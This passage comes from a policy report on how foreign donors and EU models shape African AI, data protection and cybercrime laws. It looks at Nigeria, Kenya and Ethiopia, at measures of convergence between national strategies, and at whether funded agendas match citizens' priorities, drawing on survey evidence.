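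Dated drafts would be more useful still. Ghana's two versions show that the first team's recommendations survived, that GhanaChat came later and that UNESCO's Recommendation entered during the review. This comparison would have been hard to make from the official record. Anthony and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the draft was not public, and the 2023 text is available as an unofficial copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies. AGORA lists it as enacted in October 2023, more than two years before the cabinet approved a strategy.

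Kenya's ministry did better by publishing its draft for public comment in January 2025. A table of the comments, with the ministry's response to each, would let readers see whether companies and donors had more success than citizens in changing the draft.

Disclosure should also cover money that passes through intermediaries. In Uganda, UN Global Pulse, a UN data and innovation initiative, helped with the national technology strategy and a plan for an ethical AI framework. Part of its funding came from GIZ, Germany's development agency. If the list of partners included only the UN, readers would not see Germany's contribution.

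Authors could also declare whether they or their employers expect to receive work or funding from the strategy, as the centre in Kigali did, and where they used AI to write or illustrate it. Readers have good reason to ask about AI use after South Africa's fabricated references.

There are reasons to keep some drafts private for a while. Officials may speak more freely if they know the press won't report their rejected ideas, and cabinets usually expect confidential advice. Publishing the drafts once the strategy is approved would meet much of this concern. Donors might be embarrassed if readers learned how much of a "nationally owned" strategy their consultants wrote, but that is a weak reason for secrecy.

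Even a full set of drafts would need careful reading, because a consultant may write exactly what a minister asked for, and an official may write what she thinks a donor wants to fund. Knowing who wrote a sentence helps narrow down whose idea it was, but researchers would still need to interview the people involved to establish this.

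## Rules borrowed from abroad and whether they are carried out

*Policy transfer*, the use in one country of rules or institutions designed in another, is an old and often sensible practice. It also makes a funder's influence harder to identify, because a ministry can take most of a law from another country without outside help. A rule that looks European may have come from a European aid agency, or an official may equally have found it online and liked it.

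### How rules travel

Governments borrow rules for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same law.

| Route | Why the government adopts the rule | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Refusing would cost it money or goodwill | A dated demand from a lender or foreign government |
| Imitation | The rule looks modern, or respected countries have it | Copied passages that don't fit local institutions |
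| Learning | Officials believe the rule worked elsewhere | A review of results abroad, followed by changes to suit local needs |
| Access to markets | Local companies need it to serve foreign customers | Requests from exporters, and a close match with what the foreign market requires |

Governments can also adopt similar policies independently because they face the same problem at the same time. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) warn in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* that analysts who ignore timing can mistake this for influence.

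Donors can press a country to adopt foreign rules through loan conditions, encourage imitation by paying consultants who bring templates, or encourage learning by sending officials to visit foreign regulators. Access to the European market can also give countries a reason to adopt such rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate. Transfers to other countries need extra safeguards, such as special contracts. A Moroccan call centre with French customers could therefore gain from a Moroccan law that resembles the GDPR, even if no European agency had ever funded a workshop there. Sidney (2026), in the opinion piece *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, cites Morocco as an example of a country that aligns its data rules with Europe's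 to attract that business.

One way to separate the influence of donors from that of markets is to ask what would change if the donor left. A call centre that wants European customers would still have a reason to follow European rules, whereas a ministry that passed a law only to secure a grant would lose its reason to enforce it. This test is hard to apply to the EU, which is both a large donor and a large market.

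Market access is a weaker explanation for why countries copy the EU's rules on AI than for why they copy its rules on data. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, and it has no procedure for declaring another country's AI law adequate. A Kenyan developer who wants European customers must meet the EU's rules whether or not Kenya copies them, though a similar law at home might give her useful practice.

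### Data protection

Donors paid for model data protection laws long before the GDPR. In 2008 the European Commission and the UN's telecommunications agency began a project called HIPSSA, which produced model laws on data protection, cybercrime and electronic transactions for southern Africa. Sister projects covered the Caribbean and the Pacific. A ministry with few lawyers could adapt one of these texts instead of writing a law from scratch.

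By October 2025, 35 African countries had data protection laws, according to Onunwa and Shehu. Techpoint Africa's *Africa’s AI policy* describes those of Kenya, Ghana, South Africa and Nigeria as following the GDPR. This is plausible for Kenya's law, which dates from 2019, but Ghana passed its law in 2012 and South Africa in 2013, several years before the EU adopted the GDPR. Any resemblance between those two laws and the GDPR must have another source, such as the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

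#### Who paid for Nigeria's law

Nigeria first borrowed from the GDPR in its 2019 data protection regulation. Techpoint Africa reports that parts of the text matched the European wording almost exactly. A year later, the World Bank approved a digital identity project that made a data protection law a condition of payment. The lenders therefore cannot have introduced Nigeria to the European model through that condition, though they may have pushed the government to turn the regulation into an act of parliament.

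Donors also supported the drafting of Nigeria's new data protection law. In September 2022 the head of the country's data protection bureau announced that the bureau would seek legal support for the law through the identity project, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*. The law firm Banwo & Ighodalo describes the bill as a joint effort by the bureau and the World Bank's fund for poorer countries.

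The firm worked under the project. In a sponsored article, IFLR's *Nigeria*, it reports giving "advisory, consultative and advocacy services" to officials and legislators, and helping to secure the president's signature. The article is an advertisement, so it may exaggerate the firm's importance. If the account is roughly right, the same project withheld money until Nigeria had a law, supported the drafting, and supported lawyers who urged officials to pass it, so much of the lenders' influence lay outside the loan condition.

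Nigerians wanted a law too, and had been trying to get one for nearly two decades. Several earlier bills had failed. Biometric Update's *Nigeria now has a data protection legislation* quotes Solomon Okedara, a digital rights lawyer who had campaigned for data protection rules and was also a consultant to the European Investment Bank, one of the project's lenders. His two roles show how hard it can be to separate local campaigners from donors' advisers, though his work for the bank does not make his support for the law insincere.

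#### What enforcement followed

The 2019 regulation made Nigerian companies more attentive to how they used data, and it created work for data protection officers and consultants. But Techpoint Africa identifies serious gaps, including weak penalties and no duty to report data breaches. The 2023 act added that duty, along with protections for children and limits on fully automated decisions.

Nigeria's new commission has used its powers. In July 2025 it fined the Nigerian arm of MultiChoice, a pay-television company, 766 million naira (roughly $500,000) for breaches that included illegally sending personal data abroad. One fine is not enough to show that Nigerians' data are safer.

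Kenya is a harder test because its case involved a foreign technology company, Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises and gave them cryptocurrency. The government suspended Worldcoin's operations in August 2023, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected. Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczynska, whose study Yilma and Wodajo summarise, found several breaches of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act. They also found that Kenyan institutions struggled to enforce the rules, particularly on processing and deletion. The borrowed law gave Kenyans grounds to challenge the company, but it could not give them the skills and access needed to check what happens to data on a foreign company's servers.

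### Cybercrime law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature in 2001. Countries that join agree to outlaw offences such as hacking, give police the power to obtain electronic evidence, and help one another with investigations. Countries outside Europe can join by invitation.

In 2013 the EU and the Council of Europe began jointly funding Global Action on Cybercrime (GLACY). It helped governments write laws that matched the convention and trained police, prosecutors and judges. The first project had seven priority countries: Mauritius, Morocco, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Tonga. By the end of 2018 all except South Africa had joined the convention.

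Mauritius joined in the month that GLACY began, so the project cannot have caused its decision. The others may have taken part because they already intended to join. GLACY probably helped them do so sooner and with better-prepared courts, which is worthwhile but a smaller effect than if it had led all six governments to join.

The African Union adopted its own alternative, the Malabo Convention, in 2014. It covers electronic transactions, data protection and cybercrime. The treaty needed 15 ratifications to take effect and did not get them until 2023. In the meantime, African governments passed national laws that drew directly on EU and Council of Europe texts. Yilma and Wodajo consider the Malabo Convention too brief on all three subjects to give members much guidance.

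Money may explain part of the difference, since the Council of Europe could send trainers and the AU had little to offer. But the Budapest Convention also had more useful members. A detective in Dakar who needs records from an American company gets more help from a treaty that the United States has joined. This benefit resembles market access and would remain if the training stopped.

Cybercrime laws also give governments powers that they may want even without donor funding. Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia's emerging AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes Ethiopia's 2016 law, which requires service providers to keep traffic data for at least a year. If an attack on critical infrastructure seems imminent, the attorney general can authorise interception without a warrant, and a court must rule within 48 hours.

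### AI laws follow the European model

The African Union's AI strategy encourages borrowing rules from abroad. It names three foreign examples, but the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 and the British regulation never appeared, so the EU's AI Act is the only one of the three left for drafters to copy.

African officials also had little experience with the EU's AI Act to learn from, because it took effect in August 2024, a month after the AU adopted its strategy. They could study how Europeans had reasoned about AI, but not what had happened when companies and regulators tried to apply the rules.

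The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets demanding requirements for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, and leaves most others largely unregulated. Ethiopia's draft law has a similar structure, according to Yilma and Wodajo. It prohibits certain systems and regulates by risk. It also gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute and creates criminal penalties, whereas the EU relies mainly on fines.

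Who enforces an AI law matters more than how closely its text matches the EU's. EU countries must appoint authorities that can supervise AI companies impartially. Ethiopia's institute sells AI products, so it could end up classifying a competitor's system as high-risk or deciding whether its own complies. Ethiopia could copy the EU's risk categories almost word for word and still apply them very differently because of this conflict of interest.

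Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026) reported in June that Kenya and Ethiopia had both introduced draft laws. These drafts can still change. As of July, the Blavatnik School still described Ethiopia's AI rules as policy, backed by binding laws on data protection and cybercrime.

Ethiopia has adapted European rules before. Its 2024 data protection law gives people a right not to face certain decisions made entirely by a machine, and requires organisations to report data breaches within 72 hours. Both rules have close equivalents in the GDPR. But the Ethiopian law also requires organisations to store locally collected personal data in Ethiopia, while the GDPR does not require companies to store data in Europe. A government that cared only about easy data trade with Europe would have had little reason to add this requirement.

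Kenya's AI Bill, also risk-based, would instead establish an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, according to EY (2026). Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Angola’s Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* explains that Angola's bill combines the EU's risk categories with principles from the OECD.

### Measuring convergence between strategies

Faveri and Bhasin published the broadest comparison of AI strategies in August 2026. They searched 205 UN member and non-member states and found that 95 had a strategy. After excluding those that were not public or not in English, they had 74 national documents, including updates to earlier strategies. They added three regional strategies, from the AU, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

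They first read the documents to list recurring goals, approaches and principles. They then reread each document, copied out the text that supported each item, and recorded a 1 if the item was present and a 0 if not. Finally, they totalled the results by year and compared each national strategy with the strategy for its region.

Governments agreed most on what they wanted to encourage. Support for national AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 strategies, the ethical use of AI in 68, building capacity in 61, and becoming an AI leader in 59. Only 23 made human rights a goal, and public consultation and a focus on legislation each appeared in fewer than 30. Citizens can therefore learn fairly little about what a government intends to do from its promise of "ethical AI".

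The African Union (AU) had the closest match with its members' strategies. Its continental strategy omitted only two national goals and a handful of national approaches. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI policy capacity may have modeled their own strategies on the AU's.

That explanation cannot account for the earliest strategies. Mauritius published its first in 2018, six years before the AU adopted one, so the AU could have copied Mauritius but not the reverse. Both could also have drawn on documents from UNESCO or the OECD. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that research has not yet established what caused the convergence.

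The scoring also favours regional strategies that cover many subjects. If a national strategy contained 20 items chosen at random from a list of 45, a regional strategy with 40 of the 45 would match about 18 of them by chance, while one with 15 would match about seven. The AU strategy covers a great many subjects for 55 members, so some of its high score may reflect its breadth.

Governments that share a policy item do not necessarily share an aim. Faveri and Bhasin treat Kenya's ambition to become Africa's leading AI hub as a direct reflection of the AU's priorities. Ethiopia wants to be an African centre of excellence in AI by 2035. The two governments could receive the same mark for these goals even though they are competing with each other.

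Ogoh, Eke and Stahl, also summarised by Yilma and Wodajo, read the policies of Egypt, Morocco, Mauritania, Algeria, Libya and Tunisia more closely and reached a different result. They found growing alignment with Europe and North America, and a mismatch with the Africa-centred approach that the AU seems to take. This may be compatible with Faveri and Bhasin's finding. A national strategy may contain the same items as the AU's but take its reasoning from elsewhere, and coding the items as ones and zeros would not show the difference. Excluding documents not in English may also have removed some French-speaking African countries from the comparison.

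### Why similarity does not identify a funder

A poorer country's decision to model its AI rules on the EU's is not by itself evidence of donor influence, since Brazil's better-resourced parliament has also drawn on the EU's model. Brazil's Senate approved a comprehensive AI bill in December 2024 that drew on the EU's risk-based approach. Brazil's Congress has its own policy researchers, who studied regulatory models abroad, and it is considering more than 40 AI bills. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) also finds European influence on legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye.

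Similar wording can show where a policy's text came from, especially when two documents share a mistake. The AU's strategy cites as good practice a British AI regulation that does not exist. If a national strategy did the same, its drafters had probably read the AU's. This would still not show who had paid them or whether anyone had pressed them to use the AU's strategy.

Comparing the text of Nigeria's 2023 act with the GDPR cannot show what the lenders influenced, so payment records and dates are also needed. Nigeria borrowed the European wording before the identity project was approved, but the project's legal support came before the 2023 act. This sequence suggests that the lenders had more influence over the timing and legal force of Nigeria's rules than over the choice of a European model.

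Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, told Techpoint Africa that staff from German, French and other aid agencies take part in African policymaking, where they contribute knowledge, promote their countries' interests and draw on what they have done at home. She does not think African policymakers are quite copying. On her account, a ministry might adopt much of the approach in the EU's AI Act without ever reading it.

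### Two kinds of mimicry

*Isomorphic mimicry* means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its function. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock borrowed the image from biology, where a harmless snake can avoid attack by looking like a venomous one. A government can similarly keep its donors' support by passing the recommended law and opening the recommended agency, while officials carry on much as before.

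It is much easier to check that a law has passed than to check an agency's work, so donors and recipient governments both have a reason to report the law as progress, even if they are acting in good faith.

If African AI strategies were mostly mimicry, they would tend to lack the money, legal force and monitoring needed to carry them out. Onunwa and Shehu's scores out of 24 provide some evidence on this. Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Mauritius scored well, but each had gaps in October 2025.

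| Country | Score | Money | Monitoring | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 | Possible sources, but no clear budget lines | Targets for one, three and five years | No binding AI law |
| Ethiopia | 20 | About $7.7 million for its AI institute in 2025 | No clear indicators in the AI policy | None in force |
| Kenya | 19 | About $1.1 billion by 2030, mainly for infrastructure | No clear reporting system | Bill in draft |
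| Mauritius | 19 | 25 million rupees for AI in the public sector | No detailed framework | Rules for automated investment advice only |

These countries are doing more than producing documents. Ethiopia, for example, increased its institute's budget by 42% in a year. Elsewhere, it looks more like mimicry, since few strategies had a budget, a law or a monitoring system behind them. But Onunwa and Shehu relied partly on news reports and social media posts, so they could have missed work that governments had not publicised.

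A missing budget can also mean that a strategy is new. Kenya's strategy was seven months old when Onunwa and Shehu scored it. Mauritius is a better test because it has had a strategy since 2018. It proposed an AI council that year, and in 2025 it was still setting up an AI unit in its technology ministry. It has had rules for automated investment advice since 2021. This is a modest record for seven years, but it includes real regulation in one industry.

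Governments everywhere often fail to carry out the policies they publish, including governments that wrote theirs with their own staff and money. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, the Global South trails the worldwide implementation rate by only ten percentage points, though that gap gives some support to the charge of mimicry.

*Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (Effoduh, 2026) examines the African Union's AI strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria. Effoduh argues that African governments engage in *normative mimicry*, adopting foreign models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing, and so preserve hierarchies established under colonial rule. He would base AI governance on community accountability and African philosophies such as Ubuntu, which holds that people become persons through their relationships with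 others.

Evidence about budgets and monitoring cannot test Effoduh's argument. If Ethiopia passed its draft law, funded an excellent regulator and enforced every clause, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would have much less reason for concern. Effoduh might have more, because European assumptions would then govern Ethiopian life in practice as well as in the text of the law.

His argument is easier to assess when it leads to a different rule. European data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals, while the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also recognises the rights of peoples as groups. An AI law based on the charter might let a community object to the use of its language or medical data even if each person had signed a consent form. If drafters never considered such a rule because their template lacked it, they missed an option worth having, but it would be unfair to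 call the result mimicry if they considered it and preferred individual consent.

*AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* also describes African efforts that follow the EU as a kind of mimicry, as Effoduh does. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, connect the problem to dependence on foreign technology. But adding a paragraph on a local philosophy such as Ubuntu to European rules changes very little. Nanjala Nyabola, in another study that Yilma and Wodajo summarise, criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu in AI ethics, though she thinks the ethical demands in the AU's strategy point in the right direction.

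### The case for borrowing

Writing an AI law takes time that few ministries can spare. Drafters have to define AI, decide which systems need checks, and anticipate how companies will try to avoid the rules. The EU spent years on these questions and published much of its reasoning. A ministry with two technology lawyers would be unwise to ignore that work. Using it would leave the lawyers more time for the parts that must be local, such as who will inspect AI systems and in which languages people can complain.

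Similar laws can also make trade easier. A company that operates in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria would rather learn one set of definitions than three. African countries could get this benefit by agreeing on common rules of their own, but the EU's text already exists.

Governments can adapt a borrowed law later, but Nigeria's experience suggests that the result can be a more complete copy. Within about four years, Nigeria filled several gaps in its 2019 regulation, and the changes brought its law closer to the GDPR. Nigerians may have wanted these changes, because breach reports and protections for children are useful almost anywhere.

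The larger difficulty is that a country can copy the EU's rules but not its bargaining power. Sidney argues that African governments need leverage over technology companies more than they need better-designed rules. A company that left the EU would lose hundreds of millions of customers, but leaving a small African market may hardly affect it, so a threat to exclude it carries less weight. He recommends that governments share procurement standards and bargain collectively, which would let them offer companies a larger market.

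Shilongo thinks the EU's way of consulting the public deserves more attention. She told Techpoint Africa that European consultations can last up to six months, and that the one month African governments sometimes allow is too short. A government could lengthen its consultations without copying any European rule.

### Starting from local problems and local law

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock proposed *problem-driven iterative adaptation* as an alternative to importing solutions. Officials begin with a problem that people in the country care about and look for its causes. They try a small change, check the result quickly and adjust. They also need superiors who will let them experiment, and enough people involved for a successful change to spread.

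Suppose nurses notice that an AI system for sorting patients keeps placing urgent cases at the back of the queue. Under this method, the health ministry would start by bringing together nurses, engineers and the officials who bought the system, rather than by drafting a national AI law. They might discover that the contract gives hospitals no right to see the system's error rates. The ministry could change the next contract, check the results after three months and try something else if the errors continued. A general rule would come after several hospitals had found out what worked.

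The evidence for the method comes mostly from case studies of reforms in areas such as budgeting and the courts, many of them written by people who developed or taught it. The successful teams may have had unusually committed officials who would also have done well with another approach. No known study compares AI rules made this way with imported ones. Telangana's procurement guidelines began with a problem that officials chose themselves, but it is too early to know whether the guidelines have improved what the state buys.

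The method also suits problems that officials can already see. It fits awkwardly with aid projects that must promise a particular law by a particular date, because donors would have to fund work on a problem without knowing what the solution would look like.

Ministries can also start with the laws they already have. Zambia's data protection act limits decisions based solely on automatic processing and gives people a right to human intervention. South Africa's code of practice for air pollution modelling lists the approved models and requires enough information for officials to judge the results. An official writing rules for AI in welfare offices could learn from both. Namibia's 1996 conservation law lets communities form committees to manage wildlife and share the benefits. A similar committee could negotiate with companies that want a community's data.

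Using existing laws avoids creating a second regulator for problems an existing one can handle, and it builds on skills officials already have. Existing laws can also be borrowed from abroad. Many African laws on electronic transactions, for example, follow a UN model law from 1996. They can still be a better starting point than a newly imported law, because local lawyers have had years to learn how they work.

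Botswana's act of 2014 shows that an older law may already cover some uses of AI. It holds an organisation responsible for messages sent by a system programmed to act automatically on its behalf, unless the organisation can prove that the system did not execute its programming properly. A bank whose chatbot offered a customer the wrong interest rate might therefore have to honour the offer, though it might avoid this by showing that the software had malfunctioned. With modern AI, it can be difficult to say what counts as a malfunction. Zambia's rule also has a gap, because a welfare office could avoid it by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. Closing these gaps would take a few amendments, which a small ministry could probably draft itself.

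## Whether funded agendas match local priorities

Donors find it harder to start from local problems when people in the same country disagree about what those problems are. A donor can match one group's priorities closely and miss everyone else's. The cabinet may want foreign investment, while the officials who write the policy may want staff for a new agency. Most citizens may want jobs and better clinics, and the people most exposed to harm from AI may want something that none of the other groups has considered.

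### Kenya's data workers

Data workers label the text and images that AI systems learn from, and content moderators check social media for violence and abuse. Foreign technology companies hire many Kenyans for this work, often through contractors. Just Security reports that Kenyan data labellers earn $1.32 to $2 an hour. More than 140 Kenyans who worked for the contractor Sama have been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. On Remotasks, a platform run by the American company Scale AI, some labellers in Kenya and Nigeria earned less than $1 in total for over 20 hours of work.

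Data workers have petitioned Kenya's parliament over their working conditions, but the government sees the companies that employ them as "investors creating jobs for youths". The government has a point, because a young Kenyan without work may prefer a bad job to none, and strict rules could send the jobs elsewhere. After Meta faced lawsuits in Nairobi, it secretly moved its content moderation to Accra, Ghana.

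Suppose one donor pays to train 10,000 data labellers and another pays for inspectors to visit the companies that employ them. Both donors could truthfully claim to be following local demand. The training matches the government's priority and probably that of many unemployed people, while the inspections match what the workers petitioned for.

Aid policy usually settles such conflicts in the government's favour, on the principle of country ownership. An elected government has the best claim to weigh jobs against working conditions, but it can only weigh what it knows about. Data workers are too few for national surveys to pick up, and a random sample of 1,000 Kenyan adults might not include any.

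### How to measure a match

One way to measure a match is to have each group rank the same issues and then compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If *n* is the number of issues and *d* is the difference between an issue's two ranks, then:

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

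The rankings below are invented. The citizens' column represents survey results, the strategy's column represents the order in which it lists its priorities, and the funder's column represents how much it spends on each.

| Issue | Citizens | National strategy | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and skills | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI in health care | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Online scams | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Personal data | 4 | 4 | 2 |
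| Computing power | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias in AI systems | 6 | 5 | 5 |

With six issues, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. The strategy and the funder differ by one place on jobs, one on health care and two on personal data, so the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the correlation is 0.83. The squared differences add up to 28 between citizens and the strategy, for a correlation of 0.20, and to 38 between citizens and the funder, for a correlation of −0.09.

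The funder's programme therefore fits the strategy well but bears almost no relation to what citizens want. The 0.83 correlation with the strategy is unlikely to be due to chance, because a random ordering of six issues would match the strategy that closely only about 3% of the time. The 0.20 correlation with citizens' priorities is little evidence of a relation, since a random ordering would do at least as well about 36% of the time.

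The correlation cannot show why the strategy and the funder agree. If the funder's consultants wrote the first draft, 0.83 may only reflect how much of their work was kept. The correlation also ignores amounts, so a funder that spent 90% of its budget on computing power could have the same ranking as one that spent 25%. A funder may have a good reason to neglect health care if another donor already pays for it, so it is fairer to judge all donors together.

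The list of issues matters most because the three correlations cover only the six issues on it. It omits working conditions in data work, so the funder could spend nothing or millions on those conditions without changing any of the correlations.

Whether funding appears to match need can depend on whether one compares diseases or countries. Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects by disease. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections accounted for 6% of the world's disease burden but received 34% of health aid. Across countries, however, the rank correlation between HIV aid per person and the burden of HIV was 0.71, so the money went largely to the countries that suffered most from it. An AI funder could similarly overspend on computing power while choosing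 the countries that most lack it.

Stürenburg and colleagues describe these gaps but don't treat them as proof that donors misallocated the money. A donor may spend out of proportion to the burden of disease because one treatment is much cheaper than another, because a disease is contagious, or because the government already pays for the rest.

### What happened in health aid

Researchers have compared donors' priorities with local needs most thoroughly in health. *Donor funding priorities for communicable disease control in the developing world* (Shiffman, 2006) examined grants from 42 donors for 20 communicable diseases between 1996 and 2003. Acute respiratory infections, such as pneumonia, caused more than a quarter of the burden from these diseases but received less than 3% of the direct aid. Donors also neglected malaria.

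*One step forward, one step sideways?* reports Shiffman's figures for donor spending relative to disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. At the extremes, donors spent almost $2,500 a year per DALY on polio and $0.58 on acute respiratory infections. The polio figure is much easier to defend. Vaccination had already made polio rare, so there was little remaining burden to divide the money by, and the disease could have returned if the money had stopped.

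Shiffman found that neither poor countries' needs nor rich countries' interests fully explained the pattern, and suggested that donors might be imitating one another. AI funders could do the same, especially since many already coordinate, but nobody appears to have tested this.

#### Whether HIV money displaced other aid

Shiffman later studied whether the rapid growth in HIV funding had come at the expense of other health aid. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, HIV's share of health aid in his data rose from around 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05. Total health aid, adjusted for inflation, rose from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion over the same period. Combined health aid for everything other than HIV therefore also grew, from roughly $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Of the broad categories he compared, only family planning shrank.

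This makes it unlikely that HIV funding simply replaced funding for other diseases. Some displacement is still possible, because the other categories might have grown even faster without the HIV funding. *'Show me the money'*, a study of American health aid from 1995 to 2019, similarly found that the HIV money appeared to be additional, but that the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell.

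Additional money can still go to the wrong priorities. In Rwanda, donors gave $47 million for HIV, which 3% of people had, and $18 million for malaria, the leading cause of death. In a report, the Rwandan government called this "a gross misallocation of resources" and blamed the "development partners". Recipient governments rarely put such complaints in writing, so this is unusually direct evidence of a mismatch.

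Defenders of HIV funding replied that it also strengthened health systems by paying for resources, such as laboratories and staff, that other patients could use. Grépin (2012) found support for both sides in data from sub-Saharan Africa for 2003 to 2010 (*HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different…*). HIV aid seems to have improved some maternal services, such as blood tests in pregnancy, but to have reduced childhood vaccination in some countries, particularly those with the fewest health workers. If AI funding works similarly, countries with the fewest specialists would be the most likely to lose other work when a donor funds its own priorities.

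Donors and governments can also agree on a problem but disagree about how to address it. *Competing interests, clashing ideas and institutionalizing influence* includes interviews about malaria with health officials in African countries. A Malawian official suggested that the Global Fund, a large international health donor, preferred to pay for goods such as bed nets and had little interest in programmes to get people to use them. Comparing donor and government priorities by disease would have missed this difference, because both wanted to address malaria. The same mismatch would arise if a funder paid for an AI tool to diagnose patients but not for training the nurses who must use it.

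AI has no accepted measure, like the DALY in health, for adding up the harm from scams, biased hiring software and lost jobs. Studies of AI priorities therefore have to rely much more on what people say they want.

### What leaders and citizens tell AidData

The research lab AidData has surveyed leaders about their countries' priorities four times since 2014. It has collected roughly 13,000 responses from leaders, including officials, members of parliament, and people from business and civil society, according to its *Global South leaders from 148 countries reflect on a changing development landscape*.

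In the 2024 survey, leaders could choose up to six of 16 UN development goals to show which problems mattered most in their country. *Prioritizing Agenda 2030* (Horigoshi, Custer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% chose education, 54% peace and justice (including strong institutions), 53% jobs and 43% health. It then compares these choices with donors' commitments from 2021 to 2023.

Donor money matched leaders' priorities well on health and institutions, which received the most funding. Industry and cities got more than their importance to leaders would suggest, while education, jobs and climate action got less. Education and jobs had also fallen short by this measure in the previous survey. The share of leaders who chose climate action as a priority rose from 21% in 2017 to 36% in 2024.

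The low figure for education doesn't necessarily mean donors ignored leaders, because governments pay for most schooling themselves and some problems cost more to solve than others. The leaders also include donors' local representatives, who chose education less often than any other group. Excluding them might make the gap between donors and domestic leaders on education look larger.

Leaders are not a reliable guide to what citizens want, either. In the 2017 survey, AidData compared leaders' answers with those of 10 million people in a UN survey (Wooley, 2018, *Tuned-in or tone-deaf?*). Food security was among citizens' top five priorities and among leaders' lowest. By 2024 the two groups agreed about health and education, but citizens cared more than leaders did about gender equality and clean water, and less about institutions and industry. A donor that followed leaders' priorities could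 therefore neglect what a country's poorer citizens needed most.

William & Mary reports that, in the 2014 survey, donors had more influence when their help fitted the government's priorities, and less when they spent a disproportionate amount on technical assistance, a common form of help with AI policy. But donors may send more advisers to governments that are hard to persuade, and a donor that supports what a government already intends to do will appear influential.

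None of the 16 goals concerns AI, so these surveys show only how closely donors follow local priorities in general. They give some reason to expect donors to match governments' priorities more closely than those of citizens.

### What people think about AI

Many people in poorer countries have heard little or nothing about AI, so they are unlikely to have firm views on how to govern it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries, conducted in early 2025. Only 12% of adults in Kenya, 14% in India and 17% in Nigeria had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% in Japan. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing at all.

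Even so, 91% of Kenyans told interviewers how AI's growing use in daily life made them feel. Some 31% were more concerned than excited, 17% were more excited, and 43% felt both equally. Many of them must have only just learned about AI, so their answers could easily change. Opinion also varies between countries. Nigerians were split fairly evenly, with 24% mainly concerned and 20% mainly excited, while 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited.

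Poushter and colleagues also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, but South Africans and Indonesians trusted China more than the United States. These answers mostly follow people's general opinion of each power, so they are not evidence of public demand for European AI rules. But they suggest that people might receive the same advice differently depending on which government paid for it.

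The most useful national survey is from South Africa, where the Human Sciences Research Council interviewed over 3,000 people in their preferred official language. *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (The Conversation, 2025), written by two of the survey's researchers, reports that 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% knew very little about it. Pew found that a similar share of South Africans, 34%, had heard nothing about AI, which makes both surveys more credible.

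South Africans feared losing their jobs to machines and being targeted by scams. They also worried about privacy and harmful content reaching children. They hoped AI would improve health care and create jobs, but wanted limits on its use in health care without human supervision. About 47% thought AI's social effects were largely positive, and 40% leaned neither way.

Britain and Canada, through AI4D, funded the South African questions on AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance added to the council's annual survey. That is a good use of aid, and the open-ended questions let people raise their own concerns. But AI4D pays for both AI policy work and some of the best evidence on whether that work matches what people want.

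Other surveys are harder to use. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* cites a Saudi foundation's poll in which 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians considered AI important to daily life. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 32% of Nigerians had heard nothing about AI. The polls asked different questions and may have reached different people, so a government could choose whichever result suited its strategy.

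#### Citizens' priorities outside AI

Citizens' wider priorities are better documented. Afrobarometer, a network that surveys African public opinion, interviewed 45,600 people in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Health had overtaken unemployment as the problem they most wanted their governments to address; on average, 38% put health among their top three priorities and 33% chose unemployment, according to News Ghana's *Africans Now Put Health Above Jobs as Top Government Priority* (2026). A Gallup study of 107 countries found that economic problems ranked or tied for first in 71 of them, according to Nile Post's *Global Leaders Confront Deepening 'Hope Deficit' as Economic Anxiety Grips 107 Nations* (2026).

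Afrobarometer also asked about digital safety, though not specifically about AI, in a late 2024 phone survey in Angola, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania. Asunka and English's *Connected and Concerned* reports that 52% of internet users were worried about the security of their personal information online, and only 32% felt familiar with the tools and skills to protect it. These figures exclude people who are not online, although an AI system could still turn down their loan applications.

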